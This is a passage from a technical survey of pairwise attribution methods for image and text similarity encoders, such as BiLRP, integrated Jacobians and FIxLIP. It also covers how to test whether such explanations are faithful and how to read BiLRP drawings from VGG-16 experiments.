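$$e_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[g(S\cup\{i\})-g(S)\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[h(T\cup\{j\})-h(T)\big]$$

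The first factor is the average change that the patch makes to each coordinate of the image embedding, and the second is the average change that the word makes to each coordinate of the text embedding. So the table of cross-modal values is a sum of outer products of heatmaps, as in BiLRP and integrated Jacobians, except that the heatmaps in effect come from masking. A user who has the embeddings could estimate the two averages without a regression and reuse them for other pairs, as with BiLRP.

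#### Computation and filtering

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues report that computing 2<sup>21</sup> scores by combining masks takes about as long as computing 2<sup>17</sup> by drawing a new mask for both inputs each time. On SigLIP-2, an image-text encoder similar to CLIP, combining masks made running the model more than 20 times faster and the entire procedure about 5 times faster. The overall speedup is smaller because the procedure also includes sampling the masks and fitting the regression. Heatmap methods for a single input take about one second.

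This saving requires access to the embeddings. If a service returns only the score of a complete pair, 131,072 masks require 131,072 separate calls.

The number of pairs is also a limit, because the fit needs at least as many scores as coefficients. For larger images, FIxLIP therefore computes a value for each feature that takes little compute, then models only the pairs among the 72 features with the largest absolute values, which leaves 2,556 pairs. With 196 patches and 30 text tokens, the default keeps 62 patches and 10 tokens. This filter can remove the features that a pairwise explanation should find, such as a date stamp whose match is offset by a mismatch elsewhere. The other option, fitting only the cross-modal pairs, avoids this problem.

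#### What hides a feature

For images, FIxLIP sets the pixels of a hidden patch to zero after normalisation, which corresponds to the average colour of the training images. For text, it uses the encoder's attention mask, which stops other tokens from attending to the hidden ones. It never hides the padding or the markers at the start and end of the text. Alternatives include deleting words or replacing them with a mask token, which suits BERT-based encoders such as BiomedCLIP. The score of an empty pair stayed about the same across captions of different lengths, so the constant *e*<sub>0</sub> depends little on the number of hidden words.

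FIxLIP explains the cosine similarity multiplied by a constant that the encoder learned in training, about 100 for CLIP, so an interaction of 0.16 on the cosine scale would appear as 16.

#### Recovering a heatmap

To get one value per feature, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues prove that it is enough to compute

$$e_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}e_{ij}$$

The factor *p* is the probability that the partner is visible. For the dog patch at *p* = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, the average of the patch's two increases above, 0.04 and 0.20. At *p* = 0.7, it gives 0.152.

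At *p* = 0.5 the word gets 0.10, and the two values add up to 0.22, the difference between the full score and the score with nothing visible. At *p* = 0.7 they add up to 0.284. Summing the formula over all features counts every pair 2*p* times, so the heatmap adds up to the fitted score minus the constant only at *p* = 0.5.

The coefficients, including *e*<sub>0</sub>, always add up to the fitted score of the intact pair. This score can differ from the encoder's, because the intact pair is one mask among many and the fit gives it almost no weight. Comparing the two scores takes one extra encoder call per input. A large gap means either that groups of three or more features matter or that the sample was too small.

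### InteractionLIME

InteractionLIME, which Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*, introduced, also fits a simple model to the scores of masked inputs. It extends LIME, a popular method that approximates a classifier near one input with a linear model. For two inputs the approximation is bilinear:

$$\varphi(z^a,z^b)=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,z^a_i\,z^b_j+c$$

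where *z<sup>a</sup><sub>i</sub>* is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 otherwise, *z<sup>b</sup><sub>j</sub>* does the same for word *j*, and the weights *W<sub>ij</sub>* are the explanation. Masked pairs that stay close to the original, according to the encoder's own embeddings, count more in the fit.

Unlike FIxLIP's formula, this formula has no values for individual features, so the pair values include their effects. With the four scores from the dog example and equal weights, the best constant is 0.10, the average of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. The pair then gets *W* = 0.20, which is 0.04 more than the interaction. A patch that raises the similarity to any caption can therefore seem to match every word in this caption.

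The code was not available, so Moeller and colleagues reimplemented the method to compare it with integrated Jacobians. They drew 1,000 masked pairs, hid each feature with probability 0.3, and fitted the weights by gradient descent. The results were good for words and poor for patches. They suspect the number of features is the cause, since a caption has about 10 tokens and an image about 200 patches. One weight per token-patch pair makes about 2,000 weights, which 1,000 scores can't determine. The fit also needed extensive tuning before it converged reliably. FIxLIP would be underdetermined too if it used too few masks, but it uses about 2,000 times as many scores.

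### The metagame: from heatmaps to directed pairs

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli apply the masking game to heatmaps instead of scores. To explain the heatmap value of feature *i*, they keep *i* visible, treat all other features as players, and use its heatmap value as the payoff. The Shapley value of player *j* in this "metagame" is the influence of *j* on the attribution of *i*. The heatmap value of *i* when all other features are hidden is the effect of *i* alone. This effect and the influences of the other features add up exactly to the original heatmap value.

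In the dog example, the patch has a Shapley value of 0.12 when the word is available and 0.04 when it isn't. The word's influence on the patch is therefore 0.08. The patch's influence on the word is also 0.08, and the two sum to the interaction of 0.16.

With other heatmap methods, the two directions can differ. One example is the function *f(x)* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>², which Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli use. At the input (1, 2), the output is 5, of which 4 comes from the joint term. With integrated gradients and a reference of zero, the second feature adds 4/3 to the value of the first, and the first adds 8/3 to the value of the second. Integrated Hessians give the second feature a value of 16/9 for itself, even though it does nothing alone, whereas the metagame correctly gives it zero.

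An asymmetry between two features isn't evidence that one acts on the other inside the encoder, because it can come from the heatmap method. For the same function, Shapley values divide the 4 evenly and integrated gradients don't.

For an image-text encoder with words as the players, the whole table can be computed from one heatmap per subset of words, or 1,024 heatmaps for a 10-word caption. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli compute the values exactly for fewer than 20 players and recommend sampling beyond that. They describe the amount of computation as comparable to that for the original heatmaps. This is plausible for their benchmark, because its texts name one to four objects and so need at most 16 subsets. In another application, to an image generator, each subset requires only a small calculation on stored values, and the computation takes seconds for up to 24 players on one H100 graphics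 card.

When a text named all four objects in a grid of four photographs, the heatmap method Grad-ECLIP scored 0.25 on matching each word to its own photograph, which is chance. The metagame version scored 0.84. Masking words with attention masks, deleting them or replacing them with filler words gave scores within 0.05 of each other. Another heatmap method, MaskCLIP, also scored 0.25, and its metagame version scored 0.89. These scores are for a small CLIP model. For an encoder with 32 layers, MaskCLIP produced uninterpretable maps, and Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli left that combination out of their results.

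The metagame also requires the same access to the model as its heatmap method. It needs only scores with Shapley values, but Grad-ECLIP and LRP require gradients or activations, so using either one combines masking with the earlier approaches.

### Choosing among the three families

Masking works best for questions about a few large regions. To test whether the model matches the date stamps in two photographs, a user can treat each stamp as one feature and keep everything else visible. This takes four encoder passes, two per photograph, with and without its stamp. The four-term expression then gives the interaction between the stamps in almost intact photographs, without sampling or regression.

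If the same grey rectangle covers the same corner of both photographs, the encoder may match the rectangles, which raises the score with both stamps hidden. Because that score is added in the expression, the stamps then seem to match more than they do. Filling each corner to match the image around it reduces this risk.

For detailed maps of two photographs, the backward methods are more practical. Two images of 196 patches each have 38,416 cross-image pairs, and a mask-based fit needs a coefficient for every pair. The number of passes BiLRP needs doesn't depend on the number of patches. Integrated Jacobians need more passes and can run into memory limits. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues could not run the published code on 40 GB graphics cards for CLIP with 196 patches and more than 24 text tokens.

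The three families make different errors, so applying a method from a second family to the same inputs is a useful check. A match that appears in both a BiLRP matrix and a mask-based explanation is unlikely to come from a missing propagation rule or from the model's unusual response to grey patches. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the methods also define a feature's contribution differently.

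| Family | Access needed | Cost for one pair of inputs | What the values add up to | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLRP | Activations and weights, with a suitable rule for every layer | Two backward passes per embedding coordinate: 1,536 for 768 coordinates | The dot product, if there are no bias terms and every rule preserves relevance | A missing or unsuitable rule; a large *γ* that hides negative values |
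| Integrated Jacobians | Derivatives of the encoder | The same number multiplied by the integration steps: 76,800 with 50 steps | The score minus the two scores with one reference, plus the score of both references | Too few steps; reference scores far from zero; hidden vectors that mix several positions |
| Masking, as in FIxLIP | Scores, or embeddings for faster sampling | No backward passes; about 7,400 encoder passes for 49 patches and 10 words | The fitted score of the intact pair, once the constant, the individual values and all pairs are included | Unnatural masked inputs; too few masks; effects of three or more features |

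## Testing whether a pairwise explanation is faithful

If BiLRP and FIxLIP disagree about which parts of two photographs match, looking at their explanations won't show which is faithful, because the more convincing one may only be closer to what a person expects. Researchers have instead tested explanations against the similarity score itself, networks trained to solve a task in a known way, and the encoder's response when parts of the input are removed. Many also compare explanations with boxes that people drew around objects, but this doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful.

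### Adding up the matrix

Conservation is easy to check. The matrix entries should add up to the quantity the method splits, such as the dot product for BiLRP or the four-term expression for integrated Jacobians. A large gap clearly indicates a problem with the explanation. Hessian × Product failed this check on transformers, where Vasileiou and Eberle found no relation between the totals and the encoder's output.

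A correct total is very weak evidence that a matrix is faithful. Dividing the score equally among the cells gives a correct total for any encoder and any two inputs, and so does shuffling the cells of a perfect matrix. The matrices for the selective, indiscriminate and strict encoders, which matched dog and ball in three different ways, all added up to 4, so a user who received the wrong encoder's matrix could not tell from the total.

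### Networks with a known answer

A stricter test uses a network whose task is simple enough that the correct matrix is known in advance. Eberle and colleagues wrote a small program that counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits, then trained a network to reproduce its output. Each digit is encoded as ten non-negative numbers, and the codes for different digits overlap so that the task isn't too easy. The 60 numbers for each sequence pass through two hidden layers of 100 units to an embedding of 50 coordinates. After 10,000 training steps the mean squared error was 0.001, so the network had in effect solved the task.

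The attribution matrix for this network has 60 by 60 cells. Eberle and colleagues summed the cells for each pair of digits to get a 6-by-6 table, then computed the cosine similarity between this table and the table of true matches, averaged over many examples. A value of 1 means the two tables have the same pattern.

The test compared four methods. One baseline, "saliency", squares the product of the two input values. It doesn't use the network, and it did not distinguish matching digits from other pairs. "Curvature", the squared second derivative of the score, did no better. Hessian × Product, which multiplies the second derivative by the two input values without squaring, came much closer to the true matches but wrongly gave some pairs negative values. BiLRP with *γ* = 0.09 avoided most of these errors and had the highest similarity to the true matches.

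The comparison between Hessian × Product and BiLRP is uneven because Hessian × Product is BiLRP with *γ* = 0. Anyone who chooses *γ* by its score on this task therefore can't do worse than Hessian × Product. A user with an ordinary encoder also has no table of true matches to tune *γ* against.

Eberle and colleagues argue that the program and the network compute the same function, so the same explanation should hold for both. But the two agree only on inputs that represent digits. Training does not directly constrain the network's behaviour between those inputs, and gradients depend on that behaviour. Some of the "false" negative values may therefore correctly describe the network's slopes. Two networks can also compute identical outputs in different ways, and LRP may then give them different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to LRP.

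Vasileiou and Eberle's noun-counting encoder is a larger version of the same test, but its result is less certain. On sentences from the training set, the encoder's counts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true counts and a mean squared error of 0.21. On new sentences the correlation was 0.89 and the error 0.87, so a typical count was off by almost one noun. BiLRP may therefore fall short of a perfect score partly because it faithfully reflects the encoder's mistakes. The direct comparison of token embeddings, which outscored Hessian × Product, is a sensible minimum for the test because it mostly links identical words, whether or not they are nouns.

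Both tests compared BiLRP only with simple baselines, so they do not show how well integrated Jacobians or masking would perform on a network with a known answer.

### Deleting and inserting features

The usual test for real encoders is to remove features in order of their attributed importance and track the similarity score. If the order is right, the score falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the most important features first, so a large area is better. Sammani and colleagues adapted both tests to pairs of images, with a simultaneous version that removes pixels from both images at each step and a conditional version that leaves one image unchanged.

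Moeller and colleagues used the conditional version to compare integrated Jacobians with other methods on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. One competitor is new here. ITSM multiplies the vector of each caption token by the vector of each image patch, either at the encoders' output or at the hidden layer that the integrated Jacobians use. These are the areas for OpenAI's CLIP model:

| Method | Image deletion (lower is better) | Image insertion (higher is better) | Text deletion (lower is better) | Text insertion (higher is better) |
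|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| ITSM, output | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

On images, only integrated Jacobians clearly beat a random order. On text, InteractionLIME does about as well as integrated Jacobians, and it does better on both text tests with a second model, trained on the LAION dataset and fine-tuned on COCO. Its areas with that model are 4.05 for deletion and 9.89 for insertion, against 4.32 and 9.26 for integrated Jacobians. One reason may be that InteractionLIME derives its values from the scores of masked captions, so the test resembles the data it was fitted to. That advantage disappears on images, which have many more patches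 to fit.

The image scores for ITSM at the output are far worse than chance. Inserting patches in one order produces the same partly masked images as deleting them in the reverse order, provided that both tests use the same filler. This is also why the random order has the same area in both image columns. Reversing ITSM's ranking would therefore give about 16.24 for deletion and 23.97 for insertion, almost the same as integrated Jacobians. The ranking does contain information about the encoder, but with the sign reversed. It is worth scoring the reversed order of every baseline, because the original scores alone can hide this.

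#### What one-sided deletion leaves untested

Moeller and colleagues take the steep fall in the score as a sign that their method identifies the most relevant interactions. But ranking the patches of an image requires reducing each patch's values to a single number, normally their total over the caption. The conditional test therefore checks these totals, not the individual pairs that contribute to them.

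With the second photograph intact, removing either the dog or the ball from the first lowers the score from 4 to 2 for all three dog and ball encoders. Each of the three matrices predicts this correctly for every encoder, so a method could assign every match to the wrong partner and still get a perfect deletion curve.

Testing the pairs means removing something from both inputs. Let *g* and *h* be the embeddings of two inputs, *g*<sub>−*i*</sub> the first embedding after region *i* disappears, and *h*<sub>−*j*</sub> the second after region *j* disappears. The four-term expression that defines an interaction then becomes

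$$\big(g-g_{-i}\big)\cdot\big(h-h_{-j}\big)$$

For the dog in one photograph and the ball in the other, this gives the corresponding cell of each encoder's matrix, so it distinguishes the three encoders. With 20 regions per input, it needs only 21 encoder passes on each side to compute all 400 values. The values describe almost intact inputs, so they can be near zero when another part of the picture duplicates the match.

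Vasileiou and Eberle's perturbation test examines the pairs even less directly. They rebuilt one sentence by adding its tokens from most to least relevant, and measured the distance between the embeddings of the partial and full sentences. The other sentence affected only the order of the tokens. On the 1,379 test pairs of the STS benchmark, with an ordinary BERT encoder, the area under the curve was 7.80 for BiLRP, 10.97 for Hessian × Product and 10.28 for a random order (lower is better). BiLRP had the smallest area for all four encoders they tried, though for SGPT, which is built on a GPT-type model, it was only slightly better than a random order (22.70 against 24.41). These results are good evidence that BiLRP finds the words that shape an embedding, and that Hessian × Product often doesn't.

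#### FIxLIP's version of the curves

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues remove features from both inputs together and use the pair values to choose them. For each number *k*, they look for the sets of *k* patches and words with the highest and lowest totals in the explanation, counting both individual and pair values. The encoder scores both sets. The differences between the two scores, summed over all *k*, give the area between the insertion and deletion curves. Choosing sets at random gives an area of zero on average.

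With a plain heatmap, the best set of eleven features is always the best set of ten plus one more. With pair values, two patches that are valuable only together can both enter the best set while a third drops out. There are too many sets to try, so Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues use a greedy search, which adds one feature at a time from several starting points.

On 1,000 COCO pairs with the highest CLIP similarity scores, FIxLIP had a larger area than integrated Jacobians and two heatmap methods, GAME and Grad-ECLIP. A related test used 1,000 random masks per input to measure the rank correlation between the encoder's scores and the scores each explanation predicts. The competing methods reached a correlation of only about 0.5.

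Integrated Jacobians did best in the table above, but that test measured something different. A matrix of pairs between image and caption has no values for single features, so it predicts the same score whether the input keeps only a patch, only its matching word, or neither. In the earlier example of a dog and the word "dog", those three scores all differed. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues say this omission and the missing pairs within each input probably caused the poor result. FIxLIP also has an advantage because it chooses its coefficients to predict the scores of masked inputs, and the tests measure how well it does so, with the same filler. The results therefore support FIxLIP as a summary of how the encoder responds to masking, but they are weaker evidence about which method best describes the comparison of two intact inputs.

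### The pointing game

The pointing game compares an explanation with a box a person drew around an object. Moeller and colleagues take a caption that mentions the object and add up the attributions for its words, which gives a value for each image patch. Pointing-game accuracy is the share of cases in which the patch with the highest value lies inside the box. Pointing-game energy is the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the box. If the positive values add up to 8 and those inside the box add up to 6, the energy is 0.75.

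They played the game on 3,500 COCO pairs, using only objects that appear once in the image and have a box larger than one patch. For OpenAI's model the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Median energy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0% | 72.3% |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 38.6% |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 38.1% | 29.8% |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 27.9% |
| ITSM, output | 21.4% | 18.1% |

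On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, integrated Jacobians reached 72.1% accuracy and Interaction-CAM reached 51.4%. Picking patches at random would give an accuracy equal to the average share of the picture that the boxes cover, so both measures depend on object size.

Agreement with the boxes measures plausibility, because the boxes record where people see the object, not what the encoder uses. In an example from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, CLIP's strongest interaction was between the caption token "doll" and an image patch containing the word "dollar". A faithful explanation has to highlight that lettering. If the box were around the doll, the game would count this as a miss, and it would reward a method that highlights whatever object is in view. The test therefore fails in the cases that matter most to someone looking for Clever Hans strategies.

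The game is still somewhat useful for comparing methods on one encoder. If an encoder relies on objects for its matches in most photographs, noise in an explanation will lower the score, and the gap between 79.0% and 54.6% is too large to ignore. But the score also depends on the encoder. The same method scored 63.3% on the LAION model before fine-tuning and 83.2% afterwards. A low score could mean that the explanation is bad, or that it correctly shows the encoder relying on something other than the objects.

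#### Several objects at once

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues designed a version that tests the pairing itself. They arrange photographs of four different objects in a grid and write a text that names one to four of them. A positive value counts as correct if it joins a word to its own photograph, and a negative value counts as correct if it joins a word to another photograph. The score is the correct share of the total, ignoring signs. These are the averages for CLIP with 49 patches per image:

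| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (heatmap) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (heatmap) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, *p* = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues conclude that heatmaps fail a basic check. This failure is almost inevitable, because a heatmap has to use the same values for every word. If it has no negative values and the text names *k* objects, at most about 1/*k* of its total can be correct. Grad-ECLIP comes close to that limit in the last three columns. Its low scores confirm that a heatmap can't attribute similarity to pairs of features, but they don't show that Grad-ECLIP is unfaithful as a heatmap.

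In the table, integrated Jacobians do better than FIxLIP once the text names two or more objects, though they did worse on the deletion curves. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues attribute the better result to integrated Jacobians' focus on pairs between image and text. The test again assumes that the encoder matches words to the same objects a person would. That assumption is safer here than in an ordinary street scene, because a working encoder seems unlikely to match the word "banana" mainly with the photograph of a tractor.

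### Randomising the weights

Replacing a trained encoder's weights with random numbers should change the explanation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes Adebayo and colleagues' standard test for this. The test randomises the layers one after another, starting with the deepest, and after each step computes the rank correlation between the new heatmap and the original. It catches methods that work like edge detectors, whose heatmaps look coherent but are unrelated to the model's decision. Eberle and colleagues' saliency baseline would fail the test, because a product of input values doesn't depend on any weights.

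The main evaluations of pairwise methods, by Eberle and colleagues, Vasileiou and Eberle, Moeller and colleagues, and Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, don't report this test. The closest test is in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), which studies explanations that justify a prediction by showing similar training examples. On two datasets, some of its similarity measures kept a rank correlation above 0.7 after randomisation. An untrained network can therefore order examples much as a trained one does, presumably because inputs that look alike stay alike in its layers. A faithful matrix for such an untrained network would also resemble the trained network's matrix.

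*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises two further problems. First, noise in an explanation lowers its correlation with any other explanation, so noisy methods pass more easily. Hessian × Product could therefore look better than BiLRP. Second, randomising from the top changes some activation statistics only mildly, so explanations with little noise rightly stay somewhat similar to the originals.

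If an encoder's last layer is linear, filling it with random numbers turns it into a random projection, like the one Eberle and colleagues used to shorten VGG-16's embedding. The score then becomes roughly the similarity at the layer below, up to a scale factor, so even a faithful matrix may change little. A useful test of a pairwise method would randomise all the layers and compare the change in the matrix with the change in the encoder's measured interactions.

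### The objection to masked inputs

Deletion tests and masking methods both depend on the encoder's scores for damaged inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) objects that performance may fall either because the removed features carried information or because the model is reacting to grey patches of a kind absent from its training data. It proposes remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which deletes the supposedly important features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. ROAR repeats the training five times for each combination of method and deletion level.

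Retraining after removing features is usually impractical for embedding models, since it would mean training an encoder like CLIP dozens of times. An auditor also wants to know what the existing encoder does, and a new encoder can learn to use features that the old one ignored, so its performance shows only what information remains in the data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the remove-and-retrain benchmark has a persistent bias towards blurry attribution maps.

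Two less demanding remedies leave the encoder unchanged. FIxLIP hides fewer features by raising *p*, which reduces the damage without removing it. Moeller and colleagues instead replace one object in the caption with another that could plausibly be there, so the sentence stays natural. They did this by hand for a sample of 100 COCO pairs and automatically for a second dataset. In the COCO sample, the similarity score and the attribution between the replaced word and the object's box each fell in 95.2% of cases. In the automatic set, the figures were 89.1% and 74.1%, so in at least 15% of cases the score fell but the attribution did not. Even so, the test avoids masks and checks a specific pair of word and region.

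Random deletion is only a partial control. It scatters holes over the picture, while the top patches of an explanation tend to form a block, and an encoder may react differently to the two patterns. A better control is to delete the patches ranked highest for a different photograph, because this removes blocks of similar shape from places that have no special connection with the picture being tested.

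### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a deeper objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, about what anyone can infer from an attribution. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the values add up to the model's output minus its average output over one or more reference inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

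In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), the single feature gets an attribution of 1 at *x* = 2 with a reference of 0, even though the function is flat there. The function *x*/2 gives the feature the same attribution, because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in output from the reference, and there is only one feature. But a small change to *x* affects only the second function, so someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether such a change would affect the output.

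The general theorem concerns a user who must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when one feature changes a little, such as "the output stays the same" and "the output rises". The user has a success rate for each description, measured on the worst model that fits it. Tossing a coin gives rates of 0.5 and 0.5, and always giving the same answer gives 1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with a complete and linear method, the two rates never add up to more than 1, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

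The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the reference lies at least partly outside that range. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour near the input with suitable linear pieces further away, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Under these assumptions, there is a model for every combination of attribution and local behaviour.

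Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on eight datasets and tested whether attributions reveal which features the output is sensitive to. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

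The theorems carry over to integrated Jacobians. Adding up row *i* of the matrix gives exactly the integrated-gradients value of feature *i* for the function

$$x\mapsto g(x)\cdot\big(h(b)-h(r_b)\big)$$

so the row totals inherit the problem. BiLRP falls outside the proof, because it conserves the score only in networks without biases, and those can't represent all the functions that the proof requires. That exemption doesn't make BiLRP reliable. Moeller and colleagues accept the point for their own method and advise caution about conclusions on what would happen if a feature changed.

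The theorems show that attributions alone can't provide a guarantee about an unknown model. They don't show that a particular encoder's attributions are wrong, and a deletion test on that encoder supplies the kind of extra evidence that the theorems leave out. For a suspected date stamp, it is even better to follow Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to state the question exactly, then test it by changing the input and running the model again. The matrix is still useful for finding the stamp in the first place.

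Later results identify correlated features as another problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated and equally good models rank them differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. An audit of one fixed encoder doesn't need stability across models. But neighbouring patches of a photograph are strongly correlated, which is a reason to treat a logo or a face as one feature instead of interpreting how its patches rank.

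### A minimal test protocol

A user who wants to rely on a pairwise explanation of an encoder can run the following checks in an afternoon, without any retraining.

1. Write down the question and mark the regions it concerns before looking at the matrix. A date stamp should be one region.
2. Compare the total with the quantity that the method splits. For BiLRP, do this for each embedding coordinate. For integrated Jacobians, double the number of steps and see whether the matrix changes.
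3. Divide each input into about 20 regions, measure all 400 interactions by removing one region from each side, and compute their rank correlation with the matrix, summed over the same regions. Use a few dozen pairs of inputs and at least two fillers, one of which the explanation method did not use itself.
4. Repeat step 3 with a matrix from a different pair of inputs and with plain products of patch embeddings, in both directions. If either does as well as the explanation, the explanation adds nothing to it.
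5. Randomise all the weights and recompute both the matrix and the measured interactions. If the interactions change and the matrix doesn't, the matrix describes the inputs and not the encoder.

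## Choosing image pairs and reading the result

A BiLRP matrix for two photographs has 65,536 cells, even when it passes these tests, so people usually look at a drawing of it. The examples that Eberle and colleagues published in 2020 are a good way to learn to read such drawings. Most use VGG-16 as the encoder and the activations at one of its layers as the embedding.

### From matrix to drawing

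The drawing puts the two images side by side and connects their patches with red lines for positive values and blue lines for negative ones. Eberle and colleagues make the drawing in four steps:

1. Add up the pixel values within each pair of patches.
2. Divide the sums by the fourth root of their mean fourth power.
3. Move every value towards zero by a threshold *l*, so that values below *l* disappear, and cap the rest at *h* − *l*.
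4. Divide by *h* − *l* and raise the result to the power *p*, which gives the opacity of the line.

For ordinary photographs they use *l* = 0.25, *h* = 13 and *p* = 2.

Each step can hide information. A pair of 8-by-8 patches covers 4,096 pairs of pixels, whose positive and negative values can cancel. The division in step 2 removes the overall scale, so two photographs with little in common can produce lines as bold as two near-duplicates do. The similarity score should therefore appear next to the drawing.

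The last two steps favour concentrated matches. Suppose a single pair of patches accounts for an entire score of 100. Its value after step 2 is 16, which exceeds the cap, so its line is fully opaque. If 10,000 pairs contribute 0.01 each instead, the score is the same, but each pair's value after step 2 is 1.6 and its line is about 1% opaque. With *p* = 1, their setting for faces and videos, the line would be about 11% opaque. It is worth redrawing a surprising result with *p* = 1 and a threshold of zero before concluding that nothing else matched.

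### Expected and unexpected matches

Eberle and colleagues compared photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 at layer 31 of VGG-16, the last feature layer before the classifier. One drawing compares an animal photograph with itself. The score is high, as expected, and the lines show that the eyes, nose and ears contribute most to it. In two photographs of birds, the eyes again contribute to the match, and in two photographs of aeroplanes, the front parts match.

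Other pairs match in ways a user might not expect. VGG-16 matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the two look somewhat alike and the match could help a system that searches for farm animals. In another pair, each photograph shows a large animal, but the match came from a small white calf at the right of the first photograph. A user who saw only the score would have found it reasonable and attributed it to the two large animals.

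In one pair of cluttered photographs, each with a cat, the cats did not match, and many of the lines were blue. Activations at layer 31 are never negative, so no coordinate can lower the dot product. Blue lines instead arise when a patch in one photograph raises a coordinate that a patch in the other lowers. Some may also come from the random projection that shortens the embedding to 100 numbers, because it mixes different coordinates with small positive and negative weights. These lines would change with a new random matrix.

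### Comparing layers

The chosen layer defines the encoder, and drawings can suggest which layer suits a new task. Eberle and colleagues compared layers 17 and 31 on two collections of faces, UFI and LFW, and on illustrations from early astronomy textbooks, the Sphaera corpus. From each, they took a test image and the most similar training image. The lines covered more of each image at layer 17 than at layer 31, where they concentrated on the eyes or nose of the faces and on a few strokes of the illustrations. This suggested that layer 31 had lost details needed to tell people apart.

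To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the activations at each of five layers. The table gives its accuracy on test images:

| Layer of VGG-16 | UFI (605 classes) | LFW (61 classes) | Sphaera (111 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 17 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 31 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Layer 17 was best on all three datasets, as the drawings suggested, but the drawings were a poor guide to how much accuracy would fall. The lines thinned out on the illustrations too, yet accuracy there fell by only 0.02, compared with 0.43 on UFI.

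Eberle and colleagues attribute the drop to the top layers being specialised for VGG-16's original task. Image size may also contribute. A face image of 64 by 64 pixels produces a grid of only 2 by 2 positions at layer 31, with 2,048 numbers, compared with an 8-by-8 grid and 16,384 numbers at layer 17. Repeating the experiment with larger images would help separate the two causes.

### What a measured invariance consists of

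An encoder is invariant to a change, such as a movement or a rotation, if the change hardly affects the embedding. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding is perfectly invariant and useless, so Eberle and colleagues measure invariance relative to the similarity of images in general:

$$\mathrm{INV}=\frac{\text{average score of nearby frames in the same video}}{\text{average score of all pairs of frames}}$$

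Nearby frames are at most five frames apart. On a set of sports videos, the ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 2.31 at layer 10, 2.43 at layer 17, 2.87 at layer 24 and 4.00 at layer 31. This suggests that the upper layers increasingly recognise an athlete in different positions.

BiLRP supported this reading for one of the three clips shown. As a diver rotated off the platform, the lines connected the parts of her body across frames. In a clip of a footballer taking a corner kick, some lines followed the player, but a sizeable part of the similarity came from the corner flag behind him, which did not move. In a golf clip, part of the similarity came from a small red object in the grass that a viewer could easily miss.

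Eberle and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, but here the measurement misleads the observer, and the encoder may be working correctly. It is a mistake to count a corner flag's resemblance to itself a few frames later as invariance to movement. They propose a measure based on explanations, which could use optical flow (an estimate of how each part of the picture moves) to separate the matches that should count from those that shouldn't. The three clips don't show how much of the rise from 2.30 to 4.00 came from static objects. The ratio can also rise because unrelated frames become less similar.

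Nishankar and colleagues study a related invariance with a heatmap for the cosine similarity between an image and its mirror image. Such a heatmap could highlight a flag, but it could not show what the flag matched.

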